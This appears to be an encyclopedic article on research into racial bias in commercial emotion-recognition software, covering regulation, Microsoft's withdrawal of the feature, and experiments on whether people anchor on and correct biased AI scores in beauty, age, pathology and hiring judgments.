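Many of these programs are based on the work of the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. More than 50 years ago, they showed photographs of facial expressions to the Fore, an Indigenous people of Papua New Guinea, while a translator supplied short descriptions such as "looking at something which smells bad". The Fore's answers were nearly identical to those of people in countries such as Japan, Brazil and the United States. Ekman and Friesen concluded that people everywhere understand the expressions of a few basic emotions. They later cataloged thousands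 of facial movements, which gave programmers a fixed list of things to detect.

The work with the Fore is better evidence that people agree on what an angry face looks like than that angry people make that face. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and several colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 papers on facial expressions and found little hard evidence that faces reliably reveal common emotions, according to Scientific American. They also called for more research into how people move their faces in everyday life, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Breakthrough or BS, Amazon's Rekognition is dangerous*. Barrett told Scientific American that a smile might cover up pain or convey sympathy. The magazine gave the example of a 1964 photograph of a woman who looks upset when only her face is shown. The full picture shows her in a crowd of ecstatic Beatles fans.

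Some researchers think the programs can still be useful. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, uses a modified version of Microsoft's software in robots that teach social behavior to children with autism. If a robot detects an angry expression, it makes movements meant to calm the child. Howard argued that such software can be right more often than chance, which may be enough when a mistake results only in an unnecessary soothing gesture. Barrett accepted that better-than-chance readings can provide information about a large crowd, but thought it dangerous to use them to judge individuals.

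Rhue's finding is a problem even when the software is used on crowds. Averaging over many people cancels random errors, but not errors that go in the same direction for a whole group. If a program overrates the anger in Black faces, it will also overrate the anger of a mostly Black audience, however large.

Another response is to stop claiming that the software detects feelings. Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, compared expressions to words in a conversation, which people use to influence one another. Khan and Stinson likewise recommend treating the software as a reader of deliberate signals, and think it suits communication better than security. According to The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*, Barrett believes that the meaning of a movement depends on the situation and the people involved. If she is right, a program given only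 a cropped portrait lacks much of the information it needs to read even a deliberate signal.

### Reception and Microsoft's withdrawal

Rhue's paper was downloaded nearly 4,900 times from the repository where she posted it, a large number for a working paper. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and failures involving AI, based its Incident 454 on the paper. The entry's two reports are the paper itself, filed as *Report 2549*, and a copy of her article for The Conversation. The entry covers only Rhue's experiment and includes no separate case of the software harming someone.

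Press coverage of Rhue's research has confused emotion reading with facial recognition, which matches faces to identities. Biometric Update's *Facial analysis still biased, press still confusing it with facial recognition* criticized a Baltimore Sun article for treating the results of Rhue's later comparison of three services as evidence about facial recognition. The trade publication did not blame Rhue for the mistake, since the newspaper had not quoted her using the wrong term. However, she calls the emotion-reading programs facial recognition in both her 2018 paper and her article for The Conversation.

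In June 2022 Microsoft announced it would withdraw the emotion feature from Face API. New customers lost access on June 21, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, the company gave three reasons specific to emotion: privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the difficulty of generalizing the link between expression and feeling across uses, regions and demographic groups. It also warned that customers could misuse such features to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

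NBC News cited Rhue's study in its report on the withdrawal, and her school's 2022 article mentions it right after her results, but neither is evidence that her study caused the withdrawal. Microsoft's announcement came three and a half years after her paper and does not mention her. The company said it had worked with outside researchers but didn't name them. Its reasons are closer to Barrett's objection than to Rhue's, although the point about demographic groups fits both.

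The withdrawal was also narrower than some headlines implied. The Emotional AI Lab pointed out in its *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that Microsoft had promised to retire emotion inference only in its Azure Face services. Microsoft also kept the right to use the features in accessibility products such as Seeing AI. But it retired the public smile score along with the emotion scores, so outside researchers can no longer repeat Rhue's test on its service.

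### Services still on sale and European law

Other companies still sell the feature. In December 2025, Face++'s *Face Attributes* page listed emotion, age and "beauty" among the things its software analyzes. The Chinese company Tencent offered an emotion attribute through its cloud computing service in August 2026. Amazon's Rekognition still had one in September, according to AWS's *API FaceDetail*.

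Amazon's documentation warns customers that an emotion result describes only a face's physical appearance and that they should not use it to determine a person's inner state. This partly answers Barrett's objection, but it makes a racial gap like the one Rhue found harder to defend. If scores describe only appearance, a company can't attribute a gap between similar expressions to differences in what people felt.

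On AWS's *Emotion* page, Amazon also forbids customers to use the feature in ways that violate the European Union's AI Act. The act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as images of their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Official guidelines extend the ban to hiring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. A shop may still use the software on its customers, and detecting a smile is legal anywhere if nobody uses it to infer an emotion. The ban has applied since February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce it since August of that year, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's turnover, according to the series overview, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

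The EU's reasons combine both objections. The official explanation in the European Commission's *Recital 44* cites serious concerns about the science, because expressions vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It also warns that the systems may lead to discriminatory outcomes, and that workers and students are in a weak position to resist them.

The ban covers job interviews, one of the two uses that prompted Rhue's study, but generally not the other, scanning crowds for threats. The act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, which means that companies may sell it if they meet extra requirements. Those requirements were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law postponed them when it took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for stand-alone systems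 is December 2, 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

Rhue has been especially worried about judgments of threat. She told Scientific American that people imagine they can hand over some of their thinking to these systems, and that letting software decide whether someone's demeanor is threatening is "a dangerous area". In her January 2019 article for The Conversation, she had written mainly about fairness between groups and called for "societal accountability", because the people most affected by such software often can't see it at work. In later newspaper coverage, she asked more broadly, "do we need to analyze faces in this way?" Retraining a program to score Black and white faces equally would not settle that question. Biometric Update called the question reasonable and the answer probably no.

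## Experiments on whether people correct a biased AI score

Companies that buy scoring software often leave the final decision to a person. In video hiring, for example, a human resources employee sees the software's ratings and then decides whom to interview. If the software scores Black faces more harshly, as Rhue found in 2018, the employee could in principle notice and correct for the bias. Rhue has run two experiments on whether people correct for such bias.

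The main reason to doubt that people correct a biased AI score is the anchoring effect. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25 percent, and people who saw 65 estimated 45 percent, as Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*. The wheel's number had nothing to do with the question, but people still started from it and didn't adjust far enough.

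If a person gives an AI's score a weight of w, the final judgment is

final judgment = (1 − w) × own judgment + w × AI's score.

Someone who gives the AI's score a weight of w = 0 ignores it, and someone with w = 1 copies it. If the AI scores one group 10 points too low, and the person would have been fair without it, the final judgments will be 10w points too low. With a weight of 0.4, they will be 4 points too low.

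### The 2019 experiment with Miss America contestants

Rhue (2019), in *Beauty is in the AI of the Beholder*, used press photographs of 26 contestants in the 2018 Miss America pageant, all smiling, with full makeup and similar hair. Rhue sorted them by skin color on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Face++, one of the services from her 2018 test, then estimated each woman's age and scored her beauty out of 100.

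Rhue recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Some rated the pictures without help, and others saw the Face++ score first. For age, a third group also saw how far off Face++ was on average. Beauty had no such group because a beauty score has no true value to compare it with. Each picture got five ratings in each condition, for a total of 130 per condition.

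She chose beauty and age to compare a subjective measure with an objective one. She expected people to rely more on the AI when there was no right answer.

On average, unguided raters gave the contestants 70.5 points for beauty and Face++ gave them 80.1. Raters who saw the Face++ scores gave 73.9, so they moved a little over a third of the way. But the change depended on skin color. In Rhue's model, seeing the AI's score changed a rating by

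11.35 − 2.56 × skin type,

which is +8.8 points for the lightest skin and −4.0 for the darkest. Rhue concluded that the raters had shown no bias of their own and had picked it up from the software. For subjective measures, she wrote, "bias is contagious".

### Whether the raters copied the software's bias

Rhue's regressions imply the following average beauty scores:

| Skin type | Face++ | Raters who did not see the AI's score | Raters who saw it |
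|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 83.7 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| 3 | 80.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 |
| 6 (darkest) | 74.9 | 68.6 | 64.6 |

Anchoring should pull people's ratings toward the AI's score, and it did for faces with the lightest skin. Face++ scored faces with the darkest skin higher than raters who didn't see its score, so anchoring should have raised the ratings of those faces, but they fell.

The slopes show the same problem. With each step up the skin scale, the Face++ score dropped by 1.75 points, the unguided ratings by 0.64, and the guided ratings by about 3.2. If the guided raters had averaged their own opinions with the AI's scores, their ratings would have dropped by between 0.64 and 1.75 points. If they had copied Face++ exactly, the drop would have been 1.75.

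Judging by Rhue's standard errors, the 8.8-point rise at the light end has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 4-point fall at the dark end has a margin of about 6.5 points, so the true change could easily be zero. Both margins may be wider if a few workers each rated many pictures, because one person's taste would then count many times.

Alternatively, the raters may have followed Face++ selectively, accepting its high scores for light-skinned women but discounting its fairly high scores for dark-skinned women. Much of the bias would then have come from the raters, who expressed it in how they used the AI's scores, and retraining Face++ might not remove it. Rhue could test this by showing raters invented scores with no skin-color gap. If their ratings still showed a gap, the scores could not have caused it.

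The claim that unguided raters were unbiased is also weakly supported. Their scores fell by 0.64 points per skin type. This drop was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 2.2 points to a rise of 1. That range includes the 1.75-point drop in Face++'s scores, so the raters may have been as biased as the software.

The gap in the Face++ scores was significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is weak evidence that the service generally gives darker-skinned women lower scores. This matters less for the experiment, because the 26 scores the raters saw did contain the gap.

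### Age guesses and the error report

Face++ estimated the contestants' ages at 31.6 on average, 9.6 years too old. Unguided raters were off by 8.0 years, and raters who saw the Face++ estimate were off by almost 9. Rhue found no anchoring in her regressions for age and suggested that people had disregarded the estimates because they were so poor.

Her summary figures suggest the opposite. When raters could see the Face++ estimate, the average distance between their age guesses and that estimate fell 39 percent, from 6.3 years to 3.9. The drop was about four times its standard error. For beauty scores, the distance fell 28 percent, from 13.8 points to 10.0.

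The likely explanation is that the two regressions measured different things. For beauty, Rhue used the absolute gap between the rater's score and the AI's. For age, her main coefficient of −0.61 matches the change in the signed gap, which fell from 1.47 years to 0.86. In a signed gap, guesses above and below the AI's estimate cancel out. For example, if Face++ estimates that a woman is 30, two raters might first guess 24 and 36, then 27 and 33 after seeing the estimate. Both have moved halfway to the AI's number, but their average signed gap is zero before and after, so a regression on it would show no effect.

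So the age data probably show at least as much anchoring as the beauty data. This undermines Rhue's main contrast, that people resist the AI on objective questions and follow it on subjective ones. But it strengthens her broader warning about human oversight, because raters moved toward an AI that was less accurate than they were.

The error report did little for accuracy. In Rhue's fullest model, it changed a rater's error by

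−2.43 + 0.22 × the Face++ error on that picture, in years.

When Face++ was exactly right, the report made raters about 2.4 years more accurate. At the average Face++ error of 9.6 years, the benefit was only about 0.3 years, and when the error exceeded 11 years, the report made raters less accurate. An employer would want the warning to help most where the software is most wrong. Rhue writes in the abstract that the report reduced errors, but she acknowledges later in the paper that it doesn't necessarily make people more accurate.

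One problem may be that raters who knew only Face++'s average error, 9.6 years, had good reason to distrust its guesses but couldn't tell whether to raise or lower them. If they had known that it usually guessed too old, they could have subtracted several years.

### The 2023 study of emotion scores

The first experiment's error report covered only age, so the experiment could not show whether information helps people correct a gap between groups. Rhue (2023) studied that question with emotion AI in *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*, published in *Information Systems Research*, a leading journal in her field.

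Rhue had three commercial emotion AIs and a group of human labelers identify emotions from faces in two sets of images. She looked for inference inconsistencies, her term for emotion labels that don't fit the facial expression, such as "angry" for a smiling face. She also gave the labelers the AI's scores and measures of how fair those scores were, which she calls information transparency.

The labelers could still rely on the AI and repeat its inconsistencies. Rhue found that the anchoring effect was weaker when the emotion was easier to recognize. People are especially good at recognizing happiness, for example, so they need less help with it. The AI therefore has the most influence on how people judge ambiguous faces, where they are least able to catch its mistakes. Such faces were also where Microsoft's program had shown a racial gap in 2018.

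Telling labelers about the AI's fairness had different effects for different emotions. Rhue found no evidence that this information led to "selective anchoring", in which people rely on the AI less where it is unfair and keep using it elsewhere. Some of her evidence suggests that it made the labelers' own answers less consistent.

Selective anchoring is difficult. Suppose an AI's anger scores are accurate for white faces and 20 points too high for Black faces, and a labeler gives the AI a weight of one half. Her scores for Black faces will be 10 points too high. If a warning makes her cut the AI's weight to one quarter for all faces, her scores for Black faces will still be 5 points too high, and she will make less use of the accurate scores for white faces. To remove the error while still using those accurate scores, she must ignore the AI only for Black faces or subtract 20 points from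 its scores for them. She wouldn't learn to do either from a general statement that the system is unfair. Some labelers may also be reluctant to apply different rules to people of different races, even to correct a bias.

The three services gave highly inconsistent results, which Rhue took as a reason to doubt emotion AI more generally. If a face shows a definite emotion, and one service labels it angry while another labels it calm, at least one of them must be wrong. An applicant's score would then depend partly on which service the employer bought. Customers can check for this inconsistency by sending the same pictures to several services. They don't need to know what anyone felt, as they would to test accuracy.

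### Anchoring or reasonable deference

In a 2022 paper by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, online workers predicted, with advice from an AI, whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate, but it was only about 60 percent accurate in the main task. Collins argues that workers who believed the researchers and followed the AI's advice were using the information they had, and that it is wrong to call this a bias. The measures that made workers less likely to follow bad advice also made them less likely to follow good advice, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

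Collins also thinks people rely on AI too little more often than too much. He cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI working together usually did worse than the better of the two working alone.

His objection applies to much of Rhue's 2019 experiment. The raters who saw an age estimate without an error report had no reason to think they could judge age better than a commercial product. Raters judging beauty might reasonably have treated the score as evidence of what most people find attractive. The objection is less convincing against the 2023 study, because those labelers had been told about the AI's fairness.

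A biased score affects an applicant the same way whether the employee who passes it on is being careless or sensible, but the remedy differs. More time or a reminder to think independently might help a careless employee, but a sensible one will keep following the AI until she can tell when it is wrong.

A newer experiment with medical experts shows that following advice has both benefits and drawbacks. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimates shown. The researchers could therefore compare each expert's two answers for the same image, whereas Rhue had compared different ratings made with and without the AI.

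In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first judgment and 0.44 to the AI. When they had only ten seconds per image, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but they also cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally a rational use of independent advice. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

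However, some treatment decisions depend on whether the tumor percentage is above a threshold, in this case 25 percent. Out of 560 judgments, the AI's advice led experts to correct 29 that had been on the wrong side of the threshold and to change 38 from right to wrong. Their estimates improved on average, but these yes-or-no judgments got slightly worse. Hiring is also a yes-or-no decision, so an employer who checks only the average accuracy of the scores could miss this kind of harm.

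The weight of 0.44 may be somewhat too high. Experts who look at an image a second time may get closer to the truth without help, and a good AI will also be close to the truth, so some of their movement toward the AI could have happened even if they had ignored it. Having half of the experts do the second round without the AI would have shown how much.

Hiring experiments are closer to the decisions that worry Rhue. In a University of Washington study, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without an AI and then with simulated AI recommendations. Four of the five were equally qualified, with names and affiliations that signaled race, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Without the AI, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favored up to 90 percent of the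 time, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The AI only broke ties between equally qualified candidates, so following it was easy to justify, but always breaking ties in favor of one race would shut out many qualified people over thousands of decisions.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking AI-suggested labels, those with favorable views of AI left more mistakes uncorrected than skeptics, who changed some correct labels but were more accurate overall. Seeing three errors at the start had little effect on how people treated the AI's later suggestions, which fits Rhue's finding that knowing about an AI's faults doesn't reliably help people correct them.

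### Human oversight and when to pause

In public comments in 2022, Rhue said that AI needs human intervention. Her experiments cast doubt on whether people can correct it, but her 2019 paper warned against relying *solely* on human oversight, and she wanted developers to reduce the bias in the systems as well. People can also intervene long before a score appears, for instance by refusing to buy the software.

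Two years earlier, Rhue had made a similar argument about managers in *AI's Wide Open* (Rhue and Washington, 2020), written with the data policy scholar Anne Washington. They described "premature" AI, which passes a company's internal tests but fails under normal operating conditions. Their main example was Boeing's 737 Max, whose flight-control software they counted as AI, a broad use of the term. They argued that Boeing's managers had a duty to protect passengers because passengers could not choose their aircraft. They wanted regulators to examine management's decision to release a system, as well as the technology.

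Rhue and Washington also recommended backups, many sources of information, and systems that are "legible to the last person in the chain", such as a pilot or a hiring manager. Rhue's 2023 results suggest that legibility is not enough, because her labelers had information about the AI's fairness and still did not make the selective corrections that would have offset its disparities. A manager who had seen the same information before the software went into use could have rejected it, and no one would have needed to correct its scores face by face.

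Rhue also said in 2022 that people should pause to ask whether a model is needed. She was talking about particular uses of AI, not calling for a halt to its development. The question is especially useful for subjective scores such as "cultural fit", one of her examples from 2019, because an employer has no true value to compare them with. It therefore can't measure the software's errors or give its staff even the limited kind of warning that her age raters received.
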